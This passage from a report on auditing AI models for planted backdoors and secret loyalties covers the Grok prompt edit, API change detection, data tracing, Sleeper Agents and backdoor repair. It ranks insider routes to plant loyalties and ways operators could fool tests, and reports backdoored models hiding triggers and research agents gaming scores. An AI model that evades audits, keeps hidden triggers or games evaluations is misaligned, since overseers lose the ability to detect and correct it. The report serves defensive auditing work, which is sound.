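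They tested the method while fine-tuning four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. In three of them, the last layer alone showed a marked deviation when about 10% of a batch was poisoned. The fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, showed one only at 50%. This is a serious gap, because a backdoor that made this model refuse legitimate requests already had an attack success rate of 56% at 10% poisoning. Including a few more layers made the 10% attack visible. Secret extra training steps were easier to detect than a poisoned batch. Three of them produced more than three times the deviation of a single poisoned step.

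At best, a check took a third as long as the training step. Checking all of a run that cost $30 million would therefore add about $10 million. An auditor could check random steps instead. If someone poisoned 60 steps and the auditor checked 5% of all steps, the chance of examining at least one poisoned step would be

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

for less than 2% of the cost of the run. A single poisoned step would have a 95% chance of escaping. The trainer would also have to keep the weights from every step until the auditor had chosen, and for a model with a trillion parameters each copy takes up about two terabytes.

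The method isn't yet ready for use on a leading model. Seddik and colleagues haven't tried it on pretraining, reinforcement learning or large models, and the auditor needs the same hardware as the trainer. It also works poorly with LoRA, which leaves the last layer unchanged. They report how far the weights deviated but not a detection rate or false positive rate. More fundamentally, the auditor only confirms that the trainer followed the declared recipe, so every step would pass even if the declared data contained 250 poisoned web pages.

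### The unauthorised change to Grok

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited the system prompt of the Grok account that answers users on X. According to xAI's statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Users soon noticed that Grok was bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the replies returned to normal after a few hours.

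xAI published its explanation in a post dated 16 May. It said the edit had violated its policies and that whoever made it had got around the existing review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. Neowin notes that xAI did not name the person responsible. Nor did it explain how that person had such extensive access, or why nobody noticed at first, according to heise online.

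Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports an earlier case in February, when the chatbot briefly censored some sources and xAI also blamed an unauthorised change. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents with altered prompts on X in 2025, two blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Automatically comparing the live prompt with the last approved version would have caught the May edit soonest. Hashing a prompt takes a fraction of a second, so a program could have checked it every minute and alerted someone by 3:17. Better still, the serving machines could have rejected any prompt without two valid signatures. Signing the weights would not have helped, because nobody had changed them.

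The controls xAI promised are less direct. Someone who makes an unauthorised edit won't post it on GitHub, so publication helps only if outsiders can confirm that the published prompt is the one in use. The monitoring team can react faster to strange answers, but this edit was unusually clumsy. The team might have missed a subtler one, such as an instruction to be slightly warmer about one company. A hash comparison would have caught either edit equally quickly. In July, xAI kept its promise to publish by posting the prompt changes it made after Grok consulted Musk's views. Willison (2025) points to a new line telling Grok to base its responses on independent analysis.

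### Testing a service from outside

An outsider can send the same prompts to a service every day and compare the answers. But models choose words partly at random, so two answers to the same prompt usually differ even when the model has not changed. The tester therefore has to check whether today's answers differ from the old ones more than the old ones differ from one another.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a two-sample test. The tester collects answers from a trusted copy of the model, P, and from the service, Q. For two answers y and y′ to the same prompt, the similarity k(y, y′) is the number of positions at which both have the same character. The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

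MMD = average k within P + average k within Q − 2 × average k between P and Q

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service match at 14, and an answer from the trusted copy matches one from the service at 10. The MMD is then 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If the service were running the same model as the trusted copy, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

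To see whether an MMD of 6 could be due to chance, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the MMD. The tester repeats this a thousand times and counts how often the MMD is 6 or more. If that happens in fewer than 1% of the splits, the original difference is significant at the 1% level.

The test detected compressed and watermarked models with a median power of 77%, using ten answers to each of 25 prompts. It also usually detected fine-tuning after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This is encouraging for detecting tampering, because the tester doesn't have to guess the trigger or subject of the planted behaviour.

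In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services, run by nine companies, that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven (35%) gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's published weights. One version from Perplexity differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. All of Together AI's services passed. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded Together AI and say the company did not see the work before publication.

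None of this shows that anyone manipulated a model. Companies often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run and slightly changes its answers. They may also add a watermark to the text, reuse stored answers or make a mistake in the settings. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that would affect the answers.

Other researchers found the test less dependable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), it detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5%, the same rate as raising alarms at random 5% of the time. Differences in serving software could also cause false alarms when the model was the right one. *DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative that takes one answer per prompt from the service and about 100 from a local copy, then checks where the service's words rank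 among the copy's predictions. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. The tester needs a copy of the model, so this method doesn't work for closed models.

Two later methods compare a service with its own past, which removes the need for a copy. The first, by Chauvin and colleagues, sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, together with the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. If aᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the earlier replies and bᵢ the average in the later ones, then over n tokens the statistic is

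S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

On test models with small known changes, Chauvin and colleagues' test was more accurate than Gao and colleagues' test (a ROC-AUC of 0.92 compared with 0.67) and cost about a thousandth as much. It could often detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but it did much worse with LoRA, whose first step moved the weights of one model about 3,000 times less. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, supplied the probabilities the test needs.

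The second method needs only the text of the answers. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts that leave a model almost exactly undecided between two first words. Even at the lowest randomness setting, the model sometimes answers such a prompt with one word and sometimes with the other, but a tiny change in its weights can make it choose the same word every time. Three identical replies to one prompt are weak evidence of a change, because an evenly divided model gives them a quarter of the time. The probability that five such prompts all give three identical replies by chance is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000. The researchers also counted a change only once it had lasted at least four days.

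| Test | What the tester needs | Services tested | Differed or changed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Answers and a trusted copy | 31, in summer 2024 | 11 | Under $1 per test |
| Log probabilities | Probabilities of the first token | 189, hourly over more than four months | 29 | $0.14 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices |
| Undecided prompts | Answers only | 53, daily for 23 days | 8 | $0.52 a year for hourly checks of cheap services |

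Most of the changes in the last two rows have no confirmed explanation. Of the four companies asked about suspected changes in the log-probability study, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details. One of the eight changes in the last row matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected an old Mistral model to a newer one. The log-probability test found no change in 19 OpenAI services, including one of the dated versions whose fingerprints varied so much in Ristea and Mavroudis' study. The two studies covered different months, but most fingerprint changes probably have little effect on the answers.

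These tests are cheap enough for a newspaper or a university to run on every major service, and an alarm is a good reason to repeat a full audit. But they reveal only changes since the first measurement, so a model that was poisoned before then looks stable. Testers also see only the service they connect to. The May edit affected Grok's replies on X, and someone testing the separate service for software developers could have missed it.

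A dishonest operator could recognise the test prompts and answer them with the model that was originally tested. Sending "x" every hour, for example, is easy to spot. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend making tests look like ordinary traffic, sent from different accounts and places. Varying the accounts and places would also help detect an operator who gives altered answers only to certain users, although no outsider can test from every account.

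### When the insider is in charge

Most of these controls assume that the person making an unauthorised change has less power than the people checking it. Banerjee, the co-author of *AI Integrity*, worries most about company leaders and states with agents inside a company. Besides their power to override controls, senior executives and technical leads can use versions of the model without safety training. He has ranked the routes an insider might take to plant a secret loyalty:

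| Route | Plausibility | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Open instruction in the system prompt | Low | Many staff can read the prompt and its history |
| Disguised instruction in the system prompt | High | Safety staff and testers review every change |
| Poisoned fine-tuning examples | Medium | Integrity checks on stored weights; joint approval of releases |
| Changes to the written principles used in training | High | Few people can edit them, and many can read them |
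| Corrupted human ratings | Low | Raters stay anonymous, so nobody can bribe or threaten them |
| Poisoned pretraining data | Low | Origin records; files that staff can't edit after filtering |
| Document search, tools and other components | Medium | Audits of the whole system |
| An AI research agent told to do the work | Very high | Monitoring of staff requests and of the agents |

These ratings are one person's judgement. The Grok case fits the first rating, since users noticed an open instruction within hours. The low rating for pretraining data looks less reliable. It is based partly on the assumption that an attacker would need a noticeable share of the data, which Souly and colleagues' experiments contradict, at least for a simple backdoor.

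Banerjee also expects a loyalty planted near the end of training to have the best chance of surviving, because little training remains to remove it. Auditors should therefore test the final weights, and the company should sign them before anyone can make another change. Approval by two people is weak protection if one of them decides the other's pay. The second approver should be outside the first's chain of command, and staff who approve releases shouldn't be able to practise getting past the audit tools.

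### Planted loyalties and unplanned misalignment

Despite these worries, Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment that arises unintentionally in training. One reason is that there are few plausible principals. He counts about 25 high-priority ones, mainly senior officials and company leaders, and between 500 and 2,000 including technical insiders. Auditors can test for each by name, whereas unintended misalignment could take almost any form. This advantage is limited, since direct questioning seldom exposed Lamerton and Roger's test models even when the auditor knew the principal's name.

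He also expects loyalties to differ between companies, because one attacker is unlikely to get inside all of them. A government could have several companies' models check one another's work, and a loyalty in one should stand out. This argument is persuasive for insider attacks, but less so for poisoned web pages, which several companies may collect. The check also fails if one company gets so far ahead that no other company's model can judge its model's work, which Banerjee thinks more likely than not.

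Finding a planted loyalty can also let the company remove its cause, by dismissing the person who planted it and retraining the model, whereas unplanned misalignment may return after retraining. This remedy depends on tracing the loyalty to the right person, and Banerjee concedes that a state is harder to shut out than an employee. He adds, as a weaker point, that defenders might copy the attacker's method to learn what traces it leaves.

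However, an insider may know exactly which tests the company runs and can adjust the loyalty until the model passes them. Unplanned misalignment is not designed to pass a particular company's audit, so Banerjee's claim that defending against loyalties is "strictly easier" seems too strong when the attacker knows the tests.

His most practical argument is for monitoring the logs of staff conversations with AI research tools. He expects that planting a sophisticated loyalty in a model will be too difficult for one person without such a tool, so the attacker will have to tell it what to do. That request has to be fairly specific and will probably be in ordinary language, which makes it easier to monitor than the internal activity of a very capable model.

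If staff send 200,000 messages a day and a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, a small team could read the 200 false alarms. A harder problem is that safety researchers make the same requests as attackers, but for good reasons. Anyone building test models like Lamerton and Roger's has to ask for help with planting a loyalty, and Banerjee notes that an attacker could claim to be doing such research. A register of approved projects would help reviewers tell the two apart, provided they also check that each project produced only what it was supposed to.

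An attacker may also avoid the logged tool. Lamerton and Roger made narrow loyalties with ordinary fine-tuning, and someone can run an open-weight model on a private computer, where the company has no record of the conversation. Broader loyalties may require a company's best AI system, but that is still a guess. The logs are least useful against the leaders Banerjee fears most, who may be able to exempt themselves from logging or decide who reads the logs. A copy they can't alter would preserve the evidence, but someone outside their control would still have to read it.

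## Tracing an alarm to its cause and repairing the model

Suppose a user complains that the recipe assistant recommended Brackley's marmalade in an answer about roast lamb. The cause could be a backdoor, an edited system prompt or a planted web page, or there may have been no manipulation, since marmalade is a reasonable glaze for lamb. The investigator should save the evidence before testing these explanations, because the prompt and the search results may change by the next day.

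### From a complaint to a decision

The record should contain the whole conversation, the time, the account, the settings, the retrieved pages, any stored memories, and the hashes of the weights and system prompt. The operator should take this from its own logs, because a screenshot is easy to fake. The operator should also keep a copy where the staff under suspicion can't edit it.

The investigator then tries to reproduce the answer. One failed attempt means little. If the behaviour appears in 20% of replays, the investigator needs 14 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. When a replay succeeds, the investigator can delete parts of the prompt one at a time to see which part matters. If no replay succeeds, the trigger may have been something that nobody saved, such as the date.

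Next, the investigator changes one component at a time, starting with the cheapest.

| Change in the replay | Likely cause if the behaviour stops |
|---|---|
| Turn off search, or supply chosen documents | A planted or slanted source |
| Clear the stored memories | A planted memory |
| Restore the approved system prompt and filters | An altered instruction or filter |
| Load the signed weights | A swapped or altered file |
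| Load an earlier checkpoint | Something in the training after that checkpoint |

A retrieved page can set off a backdoor in the weights if it happens to contain the trigger. Turning off search then stops the behaviour, even though the page contains no planted instructions. Giving the same page to an unrelated model helps to distinguish the two cases, because planted instructions may well affect both models, whereas a trigger should affect only the model with the backdoor.

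If the cause is in the weights, testing earlier checkpoints can show when it arose. With 64 checkpoints, the investigator tests the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and finds the interval in six rounds. This assumes that the behaviour persisted once it appeared. Early checkpoints can't hold a conversation, so the test may have to give the model plain text to continue. The interval narrows the search of the training data if the developer logged the order in which the data was used. However, a backdoor can build up over many poisoned documents, so the search should start some way before the first visible sign.

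The decision to withdraw the model shouldn't wait for that search, which may take weeks. It depends on how much harm the behaviour can do, how many users might set it off, and whether a safe replacement exists. One confirmed case of planted insecure code in a widely used programming assistant would justify withdrawal the same day, whereas a slight preference for one brand of marmalade could wait for a larger sample. Going back to the previous version is quick, but the investigator has to run the same test on it first. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a warning and a corrected version. Separately, the developer may have a legal duty to report the incident.

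### How CodeTracer finds the planted examples

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a method for tracing insecure code written by a programming model back to the fine-tuning examples that caused it. The investigator needs only the fine-tuning data and the prompt and insecure code from one reported case. CodeTracer works in three steps.

1. A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, reads the case and writes a structured summary of the unsafe behaviour. The summary names the type of flaw, explains in plain language why it is dangerous, lists other ways of writing the same flaw and quotes the offending lines.
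2. A smaller model, UniXcoder, converts the quoted lines c into a list of numbers that represents what the code does. It does the same for every function dᵢ in every training file d, and each file receives the score of its most similar function:

   score(d) = largest similarity between c and any dᵢ

CodeTracer scores each function separately, so that a few bad lines in a long file are not missed, and keeps the 500 files with the highest scores. GPT-4.1 then compares each file with the summary and answers yes or no to whether the file contains the same unsafe behaviour.

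The researchers fine-tuned models on 80,000 ordinary Python files plus 20 poisoned ones (140 for one type of attack). They tested eight attacks with three kinds of flaw, such as switching off the check that a website is genuine. They report that CodeTracer missed less than 3% of the poisoned files, although their table has a few entries of exactly 3%. The ten other tracing methods missed between 17% and 100%. A case took 47 seconds and cost $0.33. Removing the files that CodeTracer flagged reduced the attack success rate from 17–89% to 3% or less.

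The cost per candidate, less than a tenth of a cent, covers about 330 input tokens at GPT-4.1's launch price of $2 per million. Many source files are longer than that, so the actual cost may be higher.

The false positive rate rounds to zero, but CodeTracer can flag at most 500 of the 80,000 files (0.6%), so the rate would be low even if every flagged file were clean. CodeTracer flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test. With 20 poisoned files, precision was between about 22% and 44%, so most of the flagged files were clean.

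Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* points out that all three flaws are common in ordinary code, so the false positive rate means little unless the clean files include similar code. Programmers presumably made the same mistake by accident in many of the innocent files, and those files may also have helped teach the model the flaw. CodeTracer finds examples that resemble the bad answer, which is weaker evidence than showing they caused it.

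The problem should grow with the dataset. When the researchers repeated the test with eight million clean files, CodeTracer still missed no more than 2% of the poisoned ones. But if 40 in every 80,000 clean files contain the flaw, eight million contain 4,000, far more than the 480 places left on the shortlist. If such files filled those places and the judge flagged them all, precision would be 4%. The paper gives only rounded rates for this test, so the actual precision could be much higher.

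These false positives do little harm when a developer is cleaning the data, because deleting insecure code loses nothing. They matter more when the developer wants to know who planted the code. Provenance records would help, since 20 flagged files uploaded by related accounts in one month are more likely to have been planted than 40 spread over five years and 40 unconnected projects.

Gao, Quan and colleagues also tested two attacks designed to defeat CodeTracer. It missed 5% of the poisoned files in the first and 2% in the second. CodeTracer remains vulnerable to a user who invents a bad answer to get someone else's code removed, so they recommend that a person review reports first. Checking the report against the operator's logs would be stronger protection.

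CodeTracer would probably be less useful for tracing slanted answers, because a summary such as "recommends Brackley's" would also match every honest review that recommended the marmalade. CodeTracer would also find nothing if the poisoned examples looked unrelated to the behaviour, like the number lists in the subliminal learning experiments.

### Estimating the influence of each training example

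Influence methods try to measure causes directly. They ask how much an answer would change if the developer removed one example and trained the model again. Retraining once for every example is impossible at scale, so an influence function estimates the result from gradients. A gradient here is the list of small changes to the weights that would make the model more likely to produce a given text. The influence of example z on answer a is

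I(z, a) = g(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

where g(a) and g(z) are the two gradients and H describes how sharply the training error curves in each direction. Leaving H aside, the formula measures whether two texts push the weights the same way. In a model with two weights, suppose the suspicious answer has the gradient (3, 4). An example with the gradient (6, 8) pushes in the same direction and scores high. One with (4, −3) pushes at a right angle and scores zero, and one with (−3, −4) pushes the opposite way and scores below zero.

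For a model with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so every practical method approximates it or leaves it out. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) used an approximation called EK-FAC to find toxic training examples for billion-parameter models and suppress their effect during training.

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) simplified the calculation further by dropping H, compressing the gradients and using only the last four blocks of the network. The simplified method processed all 939,343 examples of a fine-tuning dataset in about an hour on eight H100 processors, so speed is no longer the main obstacle, at least at the fine-tuning stage.

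One test of the method used a case of emergent misalignment in which fine-tuning on insecure code led models to give harmful answers about unrelated subjects. It measured whether the gradients of those answers could be used to pick out the 6,000 insecure training examples from 6,000 similar secure ones. ROC-AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model. Even the lower score is interesting, because a search for similar text would have no obvious way to connect a remark about women's place in society with insecure code.

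Neither score is good enough to identify individual examples. Suppose 250 of the 939,343 examples were poisoned, ROC-AUC was 0.865, and the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width. About 55 of the roughly 9,400 examples in the top 1% of the ranking would then be poisoned. That might be enough for a reviewer to notice a pattern, but not to accuse anyone. Reddy and colleagues use the method to clean training data, where precision matters less. Removing the 20% of examples most aligned with unsafe answers made jailbreaks found by greedy coordinate gradient up to 22% less successful against models trained on the rest.

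In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked more directly whether high-scoring examples are the ones a model learned from. They trained one model on a full dataset and another on the same data with some examples removed, such as every sentence that used a particular grammatical construction. If only the first model learned the construction, it must have learned it from the removed sentences, so a good method should rank them first. They tested three approximations in small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

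The share of the ten top-ranked sentences that came from the removed set reached 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars", but was at most 30% for "himself" and "herself" and at most 35% for facts, such as which country has Warsaw as its capital. For facts in the Wikipedia model, about two-thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one half of the pair, such as Paris but not France. Keyword search found the "himself" sentences perfectly, but did worse than the best influence method on most of the other tests.

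Larger models haven't clearly done better. In a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 only 30–55% of the time. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence scores could lead to unwarranted blame.

If 250 poisoned documents teach the same backdoor, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each may have little influence by the usual definition. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that redundancy among examples lowers performance. Scoring documents in groups, such as everything from one supplier, should help.

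*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) measures a training example's effect on a direction inside the model, such as one found by a linear probe, instead of its effect on a single answer. This reduces the tendency to favour examples with similar wording, and a simplified version is more than ten times as fast. An investigator could use a direction for "favours Brackley's" instead of depending on the wording of one complaint. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) briefly trains the model towards and away from the suspicious answer, then identifies the training texts for which the model's predictions change most.

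All these scores are best used to choose what to test. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes several studies in which the scores corresponded only weakly to the actual effect of removing or reweighting the data. To show that 300 suspect examples caused a backdoor, the developer should repeat the fine-tuning twice, once without those examples and once without 300 random ones instead. The evidence is strong if the backdoor disappears only when the suspect examples are removed.

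### What Sleeper Agents found

Finding the data doesn't repair the model, which has already learned from it. More safety training, the obvious repair, can fail. The best-known evidence is Sleeper Agents, a study that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They planted two backdoors, one that made a model write insecure code and one that made it repeat a hostile sentence. Microsoft later used both to test its scanner.

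The researchers then applied standard safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (rewarding answers that a scoring model rates highly), and adversarial training, in which people or models search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. The backdoors often survived. They were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers, even after further training removed the written reasoning.

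Adversarial training had a worse effect. The search found prompts that made the model produce the hostile sentence without the real trigger, and training stopped the model from responding to those prompts. But the model still responded to the real trigger, so it had learned to recognise that trigger more precisely. An auditor testing the model afterwards would have seen fewer warning signs than before.

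The study shows that good behaviour after safety training is weak evidence of a successful repair when nobody has tested the trigger. It doesn't establish how often backdoors arise or survive in practice, because the researchers built theirs to persist and the models are now old.

### Newer ways to remove a backdoor

Repair is easiest when the investigator knows the trigger. The investigator can then insert it into 100 ordinary prompts and train the model to give its normal answers, which overwrites the link between the trigger and the behaviour. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) uses this simple method as a comparison for its own.

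Other methods rely on a trusted base model. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) repairs a downloaded LoRA adapter by turning its changes back towards directions typical of the base model. The repair takes less than 20 seconds and worked against five attacks on three models. However, a user who trusts the base model can remove the backdoor completely by deleting the adapter, so the patch is worth using only if the adapter provides a skill that the user can't train again.

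A developer can also prepare for repair during training. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) used an adapter in which only a few components are active at once. Switching off the components responsible for a backdoor removed it on at least 99.9% of new prompts, and in adapters spanning several layers this didn't reduce the model's ability to follow instructions. The pruning experiments in *ToxScreen* suggested that components overlap more in ordinary models.

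The Russian news report *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026) describes a similar approach that steers poisoned behaviour into a separate block during training. The developer switches the block off before release. In most tests, this cut the attack success rate from nearly 100% to between 0 and 10%.

The hardest case is an unknown backdoor. Several teams have tried planting a second, harmless backdoor and then removing it, hoping to remove the original too. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 such experiments. Planting the harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the originals, and removing it erased almost all the rest. When the models had up to four backdoors, planting erased only about 36%. In another test, removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of 60 others.

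*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea and reports an attack success rate of about 1% with almost no loss of accuracy. The paper says the method needs no knowledge of the trigger and no clean reference model. But its detector decides whether a model needs repair by comparing it with a clean baseline, so a user without a baseline could apply the repair but not the test. The paper evaluates the method only on backdoors planted by fine-tuning.

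In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could develop repairs themselves. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one fault at a time, such as deception, flattery or social bias. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, repeating this for up to 48 hours. The best methods improved results for all ten faults, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and also worked on larger models.

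In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It used only about 2,400 training examples to raise the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

None of the ten faults was a planted backdoor, and each had a test that the agents could use to measure progress. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents need a benchmark to improve against. If investigators had found a trigger, they could build a benchmark from it and let the agents work on the repair, though the agents might stop at a method that only hid the behaviour from the benchmark. The agents couldn't optimise against an unknown trigger.

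### Proving that a repair worked

A repair should at least lower the attack success rate. If the behaviour appears in none of 300 triggered prompts, the true rate is probably below 1%. The prompts should include partial triggers and phrases similar to the trigger, because a backdoor may respond to more than the attacker intended, as the Biden backdoor in *ToxScreen* did. The repair team shouldn't see these prompts beforehand. The repaired model also needs the usual tests of ability, because a repair that damaged its ability to write code would also reduce the amount of insecure code it writes.

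*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) describes a repair that reduced the attack success rate of poisoned adapters to 0.0% without using the trigger, but left dormant traces of the backdoor that later training could reactivate. Even a rate of zero can therefore be misleading, because companies often fine-tune a model again after checking it.

A tester can look for such traces by training the repaired model and a clean reference model, in isolation, on the same small set of poisoned examples. If the repaired model recovers the behaviour after ten examples and the clean one needs 200 to learn it, the repair only suppressed it. A white-box comparison can add evidence that traces remain if the strongest weight changes still point to words connected with the planted behaviour.

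The developer should also try the repair on test models with different backdoors of the same general type, some of them unknown to the repair team, because a single repaired model can't show how often the method fails. An auditor who took no part in the repair should then examine the repaired model alongside clean and unrepaired ones, without knowing which is which.

### When to retrain

Retraining from a clean checkpoint is safer when the investigators don't know the trigger, suspect more than one backdoor or can't explain how the first was inserted. An attacker who could write to the weights once may have done so several times, and the tests above cover only the behaviours that investigators thought to check. Retraining is also the better choice for a broad secret loyalty, since the removal methods described here were developed for triggered behaviour.

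The cost of retraining depends mainly on when the manipulation happened. If it entered during fine-tuning, the developer can return to the pretrained checkpoint and repeat a stage that may cost a few per cent of the whole run, so there is little reason to risk a repair except as a stopgap. If the poison was in the pretraining data, there may be no useful clean checkpoint, and starting again could take several months and cost tens of millions of dollars. A company might then reasonably repair a narrow, well-understood backdoor and monitor for its return, but withdraw the model from uses where a failure would be serious.

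Retraining on the same data would plant the backdoor again. The developer therefore has to find the poisoned examples or leave out every source that might contain them. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant a backdoor, so removing most of the poisoned documents may be enough to prevent a simple backdoor, though nobody has established a safe number for complex ones. The developer also has to close the route the attacker used, or an insider could manipulate the new model too.

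The old model is worth keeping offline under restricted access after its replacement enters service. Auditors rarely have a model manipulated by a real attacker to test, and they can use this one to find out which of their detectors should have raised the alarm.

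## Staff, computing and access needed

Most of the methods described so far take little money or time to run. CodeTracer costs 33 cents to trace a reported case of insecure code, and Tanveer's scanner checks a downloaded model in under three minutes. The staff who choose the tests and interpret the alarms cost more. For a closed model, they also need the developer to give them access.

### Roles

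In a small team, one person can fill several of these roles.

| Role | Main work | What goes undone without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | Keeps origin records, hashes and searchable copies of the training data | Nobody can trace a bad answer to the documents behind it |
| Machine-learning security researcher | Runs scanners, builds test models, tries to evade the team's own checks | The team doesn't know which attacks its scanners miss |
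| Interpretability researcher | Reads internal activity and compares weights | White-box access goes largely unused |
| Statistician | Sets sample sizes and estimates false positive rates | Chance differences look like slant, and small real ones go unnoticed |
| Regional or language specialist | Writes and checks prompts, recognises official phrases | Slant in languages the team can't read |
| Incident investigator | Saves evidence, replays conversations, interviews staff | Logs expire before anyone finds the cause |
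| Lawyer | Negotiates access and publication rights, checks accusations | The team sees evidence it may not publish, or names a culprit without adequate proof |

A team can easily leave out language specialists because it may not notice what it misses without them. A team that read only English would have passed GLM-Z1, which refused sensitive questions only in Chinese.

### A budget for screening 1,000 open-weight models

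Suppose a public body screens 1,000 downloaded models a year and tests the 50 most widely used for slant. The run times for the first two scans below come from Tanveer and the CodeScan experiments. The other inputs are assumptions, including $2–4 an hour for a graphics processor (GPU), one GPU per scan, and $150,000–250,000 a year for each employee with overheads.

The slant tests need the most answers. By the formula given earlier, distinguishing a favourable rate of 15% from one of 10% when testing 50 possible principals requires about 1,500 answers for each party, or 4,200 after allowing for similar answers to the same prompt. Each principal also needs a comparison party, so the total is 100 × 4,200 = 420,000 answers per model.

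| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Quick scan of rare tokens | 1,000 models × 7–146 seconds | Under $200 |
| Scan for insecure code | 1,000 × 1 hour × 1–3 types of flaw | $2,000–12,000 |
| Trigger recovery | 1,000 × 1–10 hours | $2,000–40,000 |
| Slant tests | 50 models × 420,000 answers × $0.001–0.01 | $21,000–210,000 |
| Storage and isolated machines | Allowance | $50,000–300,000 |
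| Staff | 6–12 people × $150,000–250,000 | $900,000–3 million |
| **Total (this report's estimate)** | | **About $1 million–3.6 million** |

Staff make up more than four-fifths of the total at both ends of the range. False alarms would take up little of their time. At CodeScan's false positive rate of 7.4%, 1,000 clean models would produce 74 false alarms, which would take 74 days to check at a day each. Microsoft's scanner might add another 200 that take half an hour each. One person could clear them all in less than half a year. The rest of the team would build test models, write prompts in several languages, investigate the remaining alarms and update the scanners as attacks change.

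Scanning very large models wouldn't add much to the budget. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes, so scanning it would need roughly 32 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A ten-hour scan would cost $640–1,280. The scan's unknown accuracy is a bigger problem than its cost, because Microsoft didn't test its scanner on models anywhere near that size.

### A budget for examining one frontier model

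Two recent projects suggest how much labour an outside team needs to examine a leading developer's unreleased model. METR, a non-profit, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks, and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six people will spend four months inside OpenAI, or about 104 person-weeks. Both projects involve work with internal records, models and staff similar to that needed to find planted behaviour, although neither was designed for that purpose.

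The budget assumes $6,000–10,000 per person-week for staff, because these specialists could earn high salaries at AI companies. It also assumes that the team runs 20 automated audit conversations for each of 1,000 combinations of principal and condition, and repeats them all with a reference model. For the slant tests, it assumes that the team compares the suspect model with three others.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
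|---|---|---|
| Staff | 27.5–104 person-weeks × $6,000–10,000 | $165,000–1.04 million |
| Automated audit conversations | 40,000 × $1–5 | $40,000–200,000 |
| Slant tests | 4 models × 420,000 answers × $0.01–0.05 | $17,000–84,000 |
| Reading the fine-tuning data | 1 billion tokens × $0.10–2 per million | $100–2,000 |
| White-box work | From 16 GPUs for 2 weeks at $2 an hour to 64 GPUs for 8 weeks at $4 | $11,000–344,000 |
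| Lawyers, travel and secure equipment | Allowance | $50,000–200,000 |
| **Total (this report's estimate)** | | **About $280,000–1.9 million** |

If the judge model flagged 5% of the 40,000 conversations, the smaller team would have 2,000 transcripts to read. At ten minutes each, that would take more than eight person-weeks, nearly a third of the team's time.

The budget doesn't cover checking the pretraining data. Having a language model read a billion documents would add between $100,000 and $2 million at the prices used earlier. The team could instead test the developer's own screening by slipping a few hundred harmless, marked documents into the data and counting how many the filters catch.

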